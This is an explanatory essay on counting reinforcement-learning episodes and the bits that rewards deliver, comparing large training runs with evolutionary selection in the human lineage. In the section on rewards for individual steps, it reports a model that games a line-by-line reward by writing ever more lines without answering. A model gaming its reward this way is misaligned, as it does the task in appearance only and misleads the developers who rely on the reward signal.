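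DeepSeek generated attempts in rounds of 8,192 and split each round into 16 batches of 512, one for each step. The 10,400 steps therefore used 650 rounds, and 650 × 8,192 is again 5.3 million attempts. Thinking Machines arrive at the same figure. Multiplying 10,400 steps by 8,192 attempts gives 85 million, which is too high because it counts every attempt 16 times.

DeepSeek trained its better-known model, R1, separately and in several stages. The last stage of reinforcement learning took 1,700 steps, or about 870,000 episodes if the batch size was still 512.

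The average R1-Zero episode grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over the first 8,000 training steps, as the model learned to check its work and try other approaches. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the maximum length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and episodes immediately became longer still.

### Other published runs

Many later reports describe smaller runs, often one stage in a longer process. The chipmaker Nvidia trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics in three stages of 100 to 200 steps each, according to *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025). With 128 problems per step and 8 attempts at each problem, the three stages total between 307,000 and 614,000 episodes. Its successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), includes a stage based on human preferences and another on long documents, each with about 61,000 episodes. The long-document stage ended after about 30 steps because the responses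 were growing rapidly.

Runs that train agents to use tools such as search engines over many turns can be even smaller. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) uses 1,000 travel-planning tasks, with eight attempts at each in five passes. *QUEST* (2026) trains agents for online research in 80 steps. Each step contains four updates, so multiplying the full batch by the number of updates would overstate the number of episodes fourfold. The settings in *ToolAnchor* (2026) allow 1.5 million episodes, but training may have stopped earlier, since it ran on only eight processors.

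| Run | Steps × tasks × attempts | Episodes | Maximum length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero | 10,400 × 32 × 16 | 5.3 million | 32,768, then 65,536 |
| *ToolAnchor* | 3,000 × 32 × 16 | up to 1.5 million | 10,000 |
| *Nemotron-Cascade*, mathematics | 300 to 600 × 128 × 8 | 307,000 to 614,000 | 24,000, rising to 40,000 |
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, two stages | 60 × 128 × 16 | 123,000 | 16,000 and 49,000 |
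| *QUEST* | 80 × 64 × 8 | 41,000 | 12,288 |
| *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* | 156 × 32 × 8 | 40,000 | 30,000 |

The figure for *QUEST* assumes that its batch of 64 counts tasks. If it counts attempts, the run had only 5,120 episodes.

Nvidia's larger models use bigger steps. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) trains a model to write proofs for olympiad problems, with 2,048 attempts per step, each up to 131,072 tokens long. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) uses a batch size of 4,096 and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) uses 8,192, both with 16 attempts per task. If 8,192 is the number of attempts, 650 steps would contain as many attempts as R1-Zero's entire training run, but only 41 steps would be needed if it is the number of tasks. The first reading is more likely, because the olympiad report uses the same term, "global batch size", for attempts.

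### What counts as one episode

R1-Zero's 5.3 million episodes include any groups in which all 16 attempts got the same reward and so gave no signal for changing the weights. Many newer methods discard such groups and generate more attempts to fill the batch. In one comparison in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026), DAPO, a widely used method of this kind, generated 49,152 attempts per step, three times the 16,384 it trained on. The paper's own method needed only 24,576.

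In agent training, it is less clear what counts as an episode. *psRL* (2026) describes newer designs in which several attempts share a beginning and then branch, or in which each turn of an attempt becomes a separate training sample. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026), which trains a planner for robots, got its best version after six rounds of 64 tasks with six attempts each, a total of 2,304 episodes. The researchers then selected up to 16 of the planner's responses from each episode, so the resulting 26,052 training samples depended on only 2,304 outcomes.

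The most useful episode count for measuring reward information is the number of attempts that end in their own reward. Each finished branch of a tree counts as an episode, but a turn in the middle of an attempt counts only if it earns a separate reward.

### Inferring the number from computing power

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) quotes Kaplan's post as saying that many of them used considerably fewer, and notes that Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

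The number of episodes a given amount of computing can pay for is roughly

episodes ≈ R / (8 · N · L)

R is the number of operations used for reinforcement learning, and L is the average episode length in tokens. N is the number of active parameters, meaning those the model uses for any one token. Many large models don't use most of their parameters for a given token.

The 8 is roughly the number of operations per active parameter needed to generate a token and train on it. Generating it takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Training on it takes about six more, of which two run the token through the model again and four calculate how the weights should change.

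The formula also implies that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took far less computing than its base model's pretraining. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the base model uses 37 billion active parameters, out of 671 billion, and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. If R1-Zero's episodes averaged 6,500 tokens, its reinforcement learning took about 10²² operations. Pretraining, at six operations per active parameter per token, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴, roughly 300 times as many. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) likewise describes reinforcement learning as a small part of the training cost of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3.

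Reinforcement learning probably takes a larger share now, but the size of that share is a guess. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with 10¹¹ active parameters used 10²⁶ operations in all, half of them for reinforcement learning. At 8 × 10¹¹ operations per token, the reinforcement-learning half would cover about 6 × 10¹³ tokens. That is enough for 2.1 billion episodes of 30,000 tokens, almost 400 times as many as R1-Zero had, or for 63 million episodes of a million tokens.

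These are inferences from assumed inputs, not numbers that Anthropic has published. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Episodes of 30,000 tokens | Episodes of 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 × 10⁹ | 6.3 × 10⁷ |
| Reinforcement learning gets 10% of the operations | 4.2 × 10⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁷ |
| Reinforcement learning gets 90% of the operations | 3.8 × 10⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁸ |
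| All training takes 10²⁵ operations | 2.1 × 10⁸ | 6.3 × 10⁶ |
| 37 billion active parameters | 5.6 × 10⁹ | 1.7 × 10⁸ |
| 450 billion active parameters | 4.6 × 10⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁷ |
| Training uses only a third of the attempts | 4.2 × 10⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁸ |

The last row counts every attempt the model generates. Discarded attempts take two operations per parameter per token instead of eight, so the same budget allows twice as many attempts, though fewer of them affect the weights.

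The figure of 450 billion active parameters is Vladimir Nesov's guess about Anthropic's Opus 4 models, made in a reply to backslashN. Nesov also points out that because the claim covers only "most" of the models, the largest could have used more than 10²⁶ operations, and he considers 3 × 10²⁶ for one of them. At that budget, every figure in the table outside the 10²⁵ row would triple, although a larger model would probably also have more active parameters, which would offset some of the increase.

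Several errors in the same direction would change the estimate more than any single one. If the budget is only 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of it goes to reinforcement learning, the model has 450 billion active parameters and each episode is a million tokens long, the run can contain 280,000 episodes, far fewer than R1-Zero had. The opposite choices, with a budget of 10²⁶, allow about 10 billion. Both combinations are unlikely, and 10 million to 5 billion episodes seems a reasonable range for a large run in 2026.

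The formula leaves out part of the compute used for attention, the mechanism by which the model relates each token to earlier ones. In standard designs, attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer, so the estimates for million-token episodes are probably too high.

### Why longer tasks mean fewer episodes

A fixed amount of compute limits the number of tokens a run can generate, so making episodes ten times as long cuts their number to a tenth. Oxford AIGI reports that the first version of R1 used about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem and the version released in May 2025 used about 23,000. It guesses that o3 needed about a million output tokens for tasks that take a person an hour and a half. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, training episodes are often hundreds of thousands of tokens long. The average episode could therefore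 plausibly be 30,000 tokens or a million, depending on the mix of tasks.

Part of the increase is unavoidable. Epoch AI agrees with the argument that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs, and notes that harder tasks often need more steps. But as models improve, they need fewer tokens for a given task. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. A company that kept training on the same tasks could therefore run more episodes on the same budget, but companies tend to move on to harder tasks, which use up some or all of the saving.

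Long episodes also slow down training. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) trains on 21 kinds of task together but puts complete software-engineering tasks in a separate stage, because those attempts take much longer to generate and would delay the whole run if mixed with short ones.

A real run mixes episodes of different lengths, and most of them are short. If the illustrative computing budget is split equally between episodes of 30,000 tokens and episodes of a million tokens, the run contains about 1.04 billion short episodes and 31 million long ones, so the long ones make up only 3% of the total.

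### Why repeated attempts are not independent lessons

R1-Zero's training run had 5.3 million episodes but only about 208,000 different questions. The 16 attempts in a group start from the same question and come from almost the same weights, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If the model fails because it hasn't learned a theorem, the sixteenth failure adds little information beyond the first.

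The episode count can greatly overstate how much information the rewards carry. As an extreme case, suppose a model attempts each task 16 times, always solving half of the tasks and never solving the rest. Half of all attempts succeed, so a single reward carries 1 bit. But the first attempt at a task determines the results of the other 15, so the 16 rewards together also carry only 1 bit.

*sft v rl* (2025) argues that K pass-or-fail attempts at one task carry at most log₂(K + 1) bits, which is 4.1 bits for 16 attempts. That limit counts only how many attempts succeeded, but the algorithm also uses which ones did. If the model tried one method in eight attempts and another in the other eight, knowing which attempts succeeded could show which method works, while the total alone could not. The limit is therefore too low, although the model will usually learn less from 16 attempts at one task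 than from one attempt at each of 16 different tasks.

Returning to a task later can still be useful, because the weights have changed since the last attempt. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports training models on a single problem for up to 2,000 steps. Every episode in such a run is another attempt at that problem, so the number of episodes can grow indefinitely without adding any tasks.

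The same problem affects the estimate of 2.1 billion episodes. At R1-Zero's average of 26 attempts per question, a run of that size would need about 80 million different tasks. Anthropic has thousands of training environments, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's post. With 5,000 environments, each would have to supply 16,000 tasks. Producing that many is easy for puzzles that a program can generate, but much harder for realistic software projects. A run that large would therefore probably repeat many tasks far more than 26 times.

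## How much information one episode delivers

To convert episodes into bits, we need to know how much a model can learn from each reward. A pass-or-fail reward gives at most one bit per episode, however long the attempt was. Richer feedback raises that limit but doesn't guarantee that the model learns more.

### Why a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit

Suppose a model has written 9,000 tokens of mathematics and a program is about to check the answer. The training algorithm could already calculate the two updates it might make, one for success and one for failure. The check selects between them, so it provides at most one bit. Each update contains billions of numbers, one for every weight, but the model's attempt determines all of them except for their overall size and sign.

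Thinking Machines give a formal version of this argument. The unknown is the reward function R, the rule that determines which answers score. The update from one episode is G = S · Adv, where S is the direction that makes the attempt more probable and Adv is the advantage. The model wrote its attempt without seeing R, so S contains nothing new about R. The data-processing inequality then gives

I(G; R | history) ≤ I(Adv; R | S, history) ≤ H(Adv)

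The first term is the mutual information between the update and the reward function, given everything that happened earlier in training. If the baseline is fixed in advance, a pass-or-fail reward gives the advantage only two possible values, so its entropy, H(Adv), is at most 1 bit. If the baseline comes from a group of 16 attempts, the group has 2¹⁶ possible sets of rewards, so the whole group delivers at most 16 bits.

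Most rewards deliver less than the limit. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes 60 small training runs in which a program had to memorise a secret number between 1 and N. The program needed about one episode when it was shown the number, but a number of episodes proportional to N when it was told only whether each guess was right. If N is 1,024, showing the number delivers 10 bits, but the first right-or-wrong reply delivers only 0.011 bits, because the answer is almost certain to be "wrong". A reply of "higher" or "lower" also has just two options but can deliver a full bit, so ten such replies would be enough to find the number.

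### How the pass rate changes the amount

The information in a pass-or-fail reward depends on how predictable it is. If the model passes a task with probability p, the average is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The average information from a pass-or-fail reward reaches 1 bit when the pass rate p is 50% and falls towards zero as p approaches 0% or 100%. At a pass rate of 1%, a success delivers 6.6 bits but happens only about once in a hundred attempts. Each failure delivers about 0.014 bits, so the average is 0.08 bits. The one-bit limit therefore applies to the average over episodes, and a single rare success can deliver much more.

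| Pass rate | Bits per episode | Groups of 16 in which every attempt gets the same reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.003% |
| 25% or 75% | 0.81 | 1% |
| 10% or 90% | 0.47 | 19% |
| 1% or 99% | 0.08 | 85% |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.01 | 98% |

Groups like those in the last column leave the weights unchanged. At a pass rate of 1%, every attempt fails in about 85% of groups. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) describes this as a severe bottleneck that halts learning on the hardest tasks.

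Sixteen failures in a row contain a little information, since they confirm that the task is hard. At a pass rate of 1%, a group holds 1.3 bits on average, and the groups in which every attempt fails account for only 0.2 of those bits. Group baselines therefore waste little of the available information on hard tasks, but they waste most of the computation, because the model still has to generate the failed attempts.

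The pass rate in the formula is the rate on a particular task, not the average over all tasks. If a model passes half of its tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, each reward delivers only 0.47 bits once the algorithm can predict fairly accurately which tasks are hard.

Showing the model the correct answer delivers −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model had given that answer. An answer that the model gave a probability of 1 in 100,000 delivers 16.6 bits, while a pass-or-fail reward on the same task delivers about 0.0002 on average. On average, the answer always delivers at least as much information as the reward, because anyone who knows the correct answer can work out whether a guess passes. If a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, seeing the correct one delivers 1.49 bits on average, and grading the model's own guess delivers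 0.91. At p = 0.9 the formula gives only 0.15 bits for the answer, compared with 0.47 for the reward, but the first figure is for a single outcome and the second is an average.

How much this slows training depends on how hard it is to raise the pass rate. If every tenfold increase takes the same amount of computing, a model that starts at 0.001% will spend three-fifths of its training below 1%, where an episode delivers less than a tenth of a bit. That assumption is doubtful at high pass rates, since going from 90% to 99% can be as hard as reaching 90%. But rewards carry little information there too, and Oxford AIGI points out that this could make it hard to train models to be more than 99% reliable.

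AI companies can raise a very low pass rate before reinforcement learning starts. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* describes "mid-training", an extra stage in which the model learns to predict text that resembles the behaviour the company wants. Rewards can then begin to improve the model even if only a few of its many attempts succeed.

### Information per token

Oxford AIGI's 2025 essay divides the one-bit limit by the length of the episode. An episode of 10,000 tokens gives at most 0.0001 bits per token, and one of a million tokens gives at most 0.000001. Pretraining provides information at every token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, or about 11 after allowing for how common each token is. Once a model can predict most of the text, about 3 bits per token remain. The essay concludes that the shift to reinforcement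 learning has cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

The essay calls these figures ceilings. It also checks the pretraining figure against GPT-4, which it estimates had about 10¹² parameters and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens. The parameters take up about 3 × 10¹³ bits, or 3 bits per token, which seems consistent with the pretraining figure. However, Thinking Machines cite experiments in which networks stored only about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 could have stored no more than 0.2 bits per token, so the difference between what models retain from pretraining and from rewards may be smaller than the difference between the ceilings.

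Bits per token measure how efficiently a run uses tokens to gain information. A comparison with evolution needs the total information, which bits per token don't affect when the number of episodes is fixed. A million pass-or-fail episodes deliver at most a million bits, whether each one is 500 tokens long or 500,000.

### Graded rewards

A reward with more than two levels can carry more than one bit. If the reward is the share of eight tests that a piece of code passes, it has nine possible values and can carry at most log₂ 9, or 3.2 bits. The actual amount is usually lower because some scores are more common than others. If 40% of attempts fail every test, another 40% pass them all and the rest are spread evenly over the seven scores in between, each reward carries 2.1 bits on average. Oxford AIGI notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number has a theoretical ceiling of 32 bits, but doubts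 that a model could extract more than a few useful bits.

Partial credit can help a weak model learn more. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model to answer questions using a search tool. Before training, it gave exactly the right answer to 9.2% of the questions in seven test sets. After equal amounts of training, the average was between 27.1% and 30.7%, depending on the reward. The reward that required an exact match did worst in all three repetitions, even though the test measured exact matches. Rewards that gave credit for getting some of the words right did better. One likely reason is that they give different scores to attempts that would otherwise all score zero, but the experiment didn't establish this.

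Lu (2025), in *Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning*, credits Yingru Li with another bound for policy gradients: log₂ B bits when a single advantage applies to the whole episode, where B is the batch size. This can't be a limit on the whole batch. If 64 unrelated tasks each have a pass rate of 50%, their rewards carry 64 bits, but log₂ 64 is only 6. As a limit on a single episode, 6 bits is looser than the one-bit limit for pass-or-fail rewards. The bound would make sense for an algorithm that used only an episode's rank among the 64, since a rank can take 64 values. Thinking Machines also have a log₂ B bound, but their B is the number of different values the advantage can take, which is the version that follows from the proof.

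### Rewards for individual steps

According to Lu, giving each step its own advantage raises Li's bound to the entropy of the whole series of rewards. An episode with 20 steps and a pass-or-fail reward for each could then deliver up to 20 bits, and one with a reward on every token could deliver thousands. In practice, it is hard to find a good source for these extra rewards.

*Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density*, a 2026 Stanford student project by Gernitis, compared three kinds of reward on the same mathematics problems. The first was a single reward for a correct final answer. The second came from another model that scored every line of the reasoning, and the third compared every token with the predictions of a larger "teacher" model. The model being trained had 1.7 billion parameters and solved 37.5% of the test problems before training.

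The single reward raised the model's accuracy to about 52%, while the reward on every token raised it only to about 43%. With line-by-line scores, accuracy peaked at about 48% and then collapsed to zero. Writing more lines earned more reward, so the model eventually filled the available space without ever giving an answer.

The reward with the lowest ceiling on information worked best. Neither the model that scored the lines nor the teacher had access to the correct answers. Their rewards could contain plenty of information, but it was about what those two models rated plausible or likely. Only the single reward carried information about which answers were correct. The test shows that a count of reward bits is of little use unless we know what the bits are about, but at 1,600 episodes per run it was too small to show that denser rewards are generally worse.

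### What the environment returns during an episode

The proof of the one-bit limit assumes that the model's attempt is independent of the reward function. This holds when a model works alone on a mathematics problem, but not when an agent runs code and reads the results. An error message such as "expected 7, got 5" reveals part of what the tests require, and what the agent writes next can depend on it.

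Suppose an agent has to find a random 40-bit password in a file and passes by copying it into its answer. The update makes those exact characters more probable in that context, so it depends on all 40 bits of the password. The pass-or-fail reward adds at most one bit, but the update can contain more information from the environment.

Policy gradients are poor at keeping that extra information. If the password changes in every episode, the effects of its particular characters mostly cancel out, and the habit of looking in the file remains. Information about something that stays the same, such as how a software library behaves, could accumulate over many episodes, but there seems to be no published measurement of how much does.

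Other methods use the returned text directly. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) treats error messages, records of what a program did, experts' notes and comments from other models as one kind of feedback. A 50-token error message could hold about 150 bits at 3 bits per token, though much of that would be irrelevant to the task.

In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a model attempts a problem and receives feedback. It then recalculates the probability of each token in its attempt, taking the feedback into account. Training moves the model's original predictions towards these revised ones, so every token receives its own correction. On scientific reasoning, tool use and programming problems, models trained this way learned from fewer attempts and reached higher accuracy than models trained on rewards alone.

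The method also did better when the environment returned only a reward. There, it used the model's successful attempts as feedback on the failed ones. The rewards contained no more information than before, so the improvement must have come from using that information better. An ordinary policy gradient therefore probably learns much less from each episode than the reward allows.

Thinking Machines also says its claim applies only to policy gradient methods. An algorithm that trains an agent to predict what the environment will do next could learn from every observation, including those in failed attempts.

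### How small an update can be

If rewards deliver so few bits, a small change to the model should be able to hold them. Researchers test this with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small adapter beside them. Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a large table of weights, W. LoRA replaces this table with

W + (α/r)BA

where B is a table with only r columns, A is a table with only r rows, and α is a constant that scales the change. The number r is the adapter's rank. A 4,096 × 4,096 table has 16.8 million weights, but a rank-1 adapter for it has only 8,192 trainable numbers.

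Thinking Machines tested rank-1 adapters by training Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of mathematics problems. They tried a range of learning rates, which set the size of each update, for both the adapters and the full model. At the best learning rates, the adapters matched the accuracy of full training, within the noise. Thinking Machines chose Llama because Alibaba's newer Qwen models had been pretrained partly on data that improves their mathematics. A larger experiment on a Qwen model gave the same result. When they instead trained models to copy worked examples, low-rank adapters fell behind full training on large datasets, apparently because the adapters ran out of capacity.

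The match is consistent with one bit per episode but doesn't establish it. The adapter had about 3 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it could hold 6 million bits, or about 19 for each of the 320,000 episodes, so the experiment would probably have come out the same if every episode had delivered 10 bits.

Gernitis tested the link between reward bits and adapter size. If rewards on every token deliver far more information, training with them should require a larger adapter. A rank-1 adapter matched full training with all three kinds of reward, and Gernitis concludes that the capacity theory is false, but the runs were too short to show this. Each contained at most about 2.5 million tokens, and a rank-1 adapter for a model of the size used has roughly a million parameters, enough to store around 2 million bits. Even at one bit per token, the densest reward would barely have filled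 the adapter.

### Training with 13 numbers

TinyLoRA, the method behind the 13-parameter run, shrinks the adapter much further. Morris and colleagues first find the most important directions in each table of weights, then mix a few of them using random tables that stay fixed throughout training. Training changes only the numbers that set how much of each random mixture to add, and every layer can share the same numbers.

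The school mathematics problems in that run come from a standard set called GSM8K. Training 120 numbers instead of 13 raised the model's accuracy from 91% to 95%, and training just one number added about 4 percentage points to the untrained model's score. Training the same adapters to copy worked solutions raised accuracy only to 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that copying forces the model to store irrelevant details, such as the wording of each solution.

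The model learned less than the gain from 76% to 91% suggests. In a second set of experiments with different settings, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% after training 13 numbers. Most of the original improvement may therefore have come from how the model was prompted and how it presented its answers.

Six sets of harder mathematics problems provide better evidence. The model's average score on them rose from 40.3% to 50.1% when training adjusted only 13 numbers, to 53.2% with 196, and to 55.2% with full training. Adjusting 13 numbers therefore produced about two-thirds of the improvement from full training. Smaller models needed larger updates. With 16 numbers, a 3-billion-parameter model achieved less than a third of its gain from full training.

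The 208 bits in those 13 numbers are therefore enough to produce two-thirds of the improvement, but only when they adjust a model that already has most of the skill. Similarly, one bit can switch a phone's menus from English to French because the French text is already on the phone.

The random mixtures support the same conclusion. If better versions of the model were rare, 13 directions picked at random, without regard to mathematics, would probably have missed them all. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only needed to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions.

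Differences between models support this. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trainable numbers as Llama models to reach the same accuracy, and Llama barely improved with fewer than five. Gernitis found another sign that the skill was already there. Before training, the 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 53.5% of problems at least once in four attempts, and after training on final answers, it solved about 52% on the first attempt. The rewards seem mainly to have made existing successes more reliable, although the two tests used somewhat different settings.

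In an ordinary run, which can change every weight, a model might also memorise answers to particular problems or pick up habits that don't affect its score. Those changes would count as retained information even though the model doesn't need them.

### Replications and failures

Small adapters have worked in other experiments too. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and its results rivalled those of other reinforcement-learning runs on the same base model. Their best version solved 43% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition and cost about $9 to train and test.

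Kazakov and Javat (2026) got more mixed results in *Structure Over Scale*. They trained Qwen3-8B on 5,399 very hard mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. A rank-1 adapter reached 79.3% accuracy, against 77.3% for full training. The difference is well within the noise, since full training averaged 73.2% over three runs with a standard deviation of 7.6 points. Larger adapters did far worse, at 4.7% for rank 128 and 2.3% for rank 256.

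A larger adapter can hold everything a smaller one can, so these failures can't come from a lack of capacity. Kazakov and Javat attribute them to unstable training. They used the same learning rate for every rank, whereas Thinking Machines tuned its learning rate and saw no such collapse on the same base model.

After training on 10,000 logic puzzles, Qwen3-8B solved 11.8% of the test puzzles with a rank-8 adapter and 19.1% with full training. At eight attempts per puzzle, one pass through the set delivers at most 80,000 bits of pass-or-fail rewards. The adapter's 22 million parameters had ample room for that information, but training didn't find an equally good way to use them. A different kind of adapter with 35 million parameters reached 20.6%. Kazakov and Javat ran each version only once, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

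Two other models barely learned from the hard math problems. Llama 3.1 8B reached at most 3.9% with any adapter, and Apertus 8B reached 3.5%. Kazakov and Javat suspect that the amount of pretraining matters, since Qwen3-8B was pretrained on more than twice as much text as either. A simpler explanation is that the two models almost never solved a problem, so all eight attempts failed in nearly every group and the rewards for correct answers carried almost no information. On an easier set of math problems, Llama 3.1 8B reached about 30% with a rank-16 adapter.

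## The two totals side by side

The most information that selection could have added to the human lineage since its split from chimpanzees is close to the most that rewards could supply in a large training run today. But both estimates are so uncertain that either total could be hundreds of times the other. The total for R1-Zero, a smaller run, is well below the evolutionary maximum.

| Bits | Low | Central | High |
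|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, human lineage | 1 × 10⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁹ |
| Ceiling, human lineage, by the older limits | 2.5 × 10⁴ | 7 × 10⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁵ |
| Ceiling, R1-Zero | – | 5.3 × 10⁶ | – |
| Ceiling, large run in 2026 | 1 × 10⁷ | 4 × 10⁸ | 5 × 10⁹ |
| Retained, human lineage | 1.3 × 10⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁶ |
| Retained, large run | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The training ceilings assume one bit per episode. The central figure for a large run is the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, between 63 million episodes of a million tokens and 2.1 billion episodes of 30,000 tokens. It implies an average of about 170,000 tokens per episode, which seems realistic because *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a Chinese reasoning model, gives an average of roughly 110,000 to 150,000.

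Developers add a little more information when they pick the best of several finished runs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that choosing among N candidates conveys at most log₂ N bits about which answers are correct, so picking one of eight runs adds at most 3 bits. One bit can be enough to choose a perfect candidate over a poor one, but a few bits are negligible in a total of millions.

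Only the evolutionary side has an estimate of retained information. The table uses 7 bits per selected change, which is the figure comparable with the ceiling. Nobody seems to have measured how much information a large run retains when training can change every weight. The PAC-Bayes method in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* might offer a way to measure this. PAC-Bayes guarantees depend on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probability distributions of the weights after and before training, which is a measure of information.

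The human lineage's total is an estimate of the information it kept, while each run's total is an upper limit on what it could have kept. Comparing them shows which kept more only if the lineage's total is larger. The 13-parameter run received at most 90,000 bits of reward, so if the central estimate for the lineage is right, the lineage kept more than twice as much as that run could have. R1-Zero's upper limit is almost five times the high estimate for the lineage, so R1-Zero could have kept more or less than the lineage did.

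*Information content of human intelligence and life* (Smith, 2006) provides a rough check on the evolutionary figure. Smith estimates that a blueprint for human intelligence, as opposed to an unintelligent animal, takes about 6 or 81 kilobytes (about 50,000 or 650,000 bits), depending on which of two extreme models is right. The central estimate of 220,000 bits lies between them. But this agreement is weak support, because Smith counts only intelligence and compares humans with an animal much less capable than a chimpanzee.

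### How many episodes would match evolution

A run would need 150 million episodes at one bit each to match the central evolutionary ceiling. It would need 500 million at 0.3 bits each, which is what a pass-or-fail reward carries when the pass rate is about 5% or 95%. These totals are 28 and 94 times the number of episodes in R1-Zero's run.

| Evolutionary ceiling | Episodes needed at 1 bit | Episodes needed at 0.3 bits |
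|---|---|---|
| 2.5 × 10⁵ bits (older limits, high) | 250,000 | 830,000 |
| 1 × 10⁷ bits (low) | 10 million | 33 million |
| 1.5 × 10⁸ bits (central) | 150 million | 500 million |
| 3 × 10⁹ bits (high) | 3 billion | 10 billion |

Whether a company can run 150 million episodes depends mainly on their length. For a model with 10¹¹ active parameters, they would take about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations at 30,000 tokens each, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ at a million tokens each. By comparison, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan puts the total training compute of most Claude models released in 2026 below 10²⁶ operations.

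*MiMo-V2.6* uses 1,568 tasks per step with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 episodes, so 212 steps contain as many episodes as R1-Zero's whole run. Matching the central ceiling would take about 6,000 steps at one bit per episode, or 20,000 at 0.3 bits. At 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens per step, 6,000 steps would process 16 to 22 trillion tokens, more than the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to pretrain R1-Zero's base model.

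Most runs probably stop well before that. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, reinforcement learning often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred to a few thousand steps, and ten steps can be enough for a strong improvement.

The cost of the MiMo run also suggests that it fell short. Reinforcement learning for the larger of the two MiMo models cost $2.6 million, which would buy roughly 10²⁴ operations at about $2 per processor-hour. A run of 6,000 steps would fit that budget only if the model had no more than about 10 billion active parameters, and leading models usually have several times as many.

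### Lives and episodes

Evolution's closest equivalent to an episode is the life of one organism. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 post about why AI models need so much more data than people, describes each lifetime as one rollout in a larger process that optimised for reproduction. The mathematics partly supports this comparison. Hledík and colleagues note that in a genetic algorithm, a program that evolves solutions to a problem, the population size is the number of candidates it has to evaluate. Their bound is proportional to population size, just as the reward ceiling is proportional to the number of episodes.

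An effective population of 10,000 over 250,000 generations makes 2.5 billion effective lives. That is about 470 times the number of episodes in R1-Zero's run, but slightly more than the 2.1 billion short episodes that the illustrative computing budget would allow. The number of people and earlier hominins who actually lived must be much larger.

In the 600-bit example, each effective life contributes at most 0.06 bits, so one episode at its one-bit maximum carries as much information as about 17 lives. A pass-or-fail reward drops to 0.06 bits only when the pass rate is around 0.7% or 99.3%. A life contributes so little because the example assumes only modest genetic differences in fitness.

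One bit per episode is also a more generous assumption than 0.06 bits per life. It assumes the model passes every task exactly half the time, whereas the evolutionary figure assumes a plausible amount of variation in fitness. If selection instead removed half of every generation purely by their genes, as in MacKay's model, each life could contribute up to 2 bits. The ceiling for the lineage would then rise to 5 × 10⁹ bits, as high as the highest estimate for a training run. No human population could have faced such selection for six million years, and few training runs have a 50% pass rate on every task. A fairer comparison would use a realistic pass rate. At 0.3 bits per episode, the central figure for a large run falls to 1.1 × 10⁸ bits, slightly below the evolutionary ceiling at 0.06 bits per life.

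### Earlier comparisons

No published estimate seems to compare human evolution with the training of a language model in bits. The nearest precedent is Lucas's *Investigating Learning Rates for Evolution and Temporal Difference Learning*, which calculates upper limits on how many bits each of two methods for training game-playing programs can gain from one game.

In the evolutionary method, every program in a population plays every other program twice, once with each colour, and the winner becomes the parent of the next generation. Choosing one parent out of n conveys at most log₂ n bits, and a league of n programs needs n(n − 1) games, so the limit is

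log₂ n / [n(n − 1)] bits per game

Selection yields 0.5 bits per game with two programs but 0.006 with thirty, because 870 games lead to a single choice of 4.9 bits. Selecting more than one parent would use more of the information in the results, until half the population breeds.

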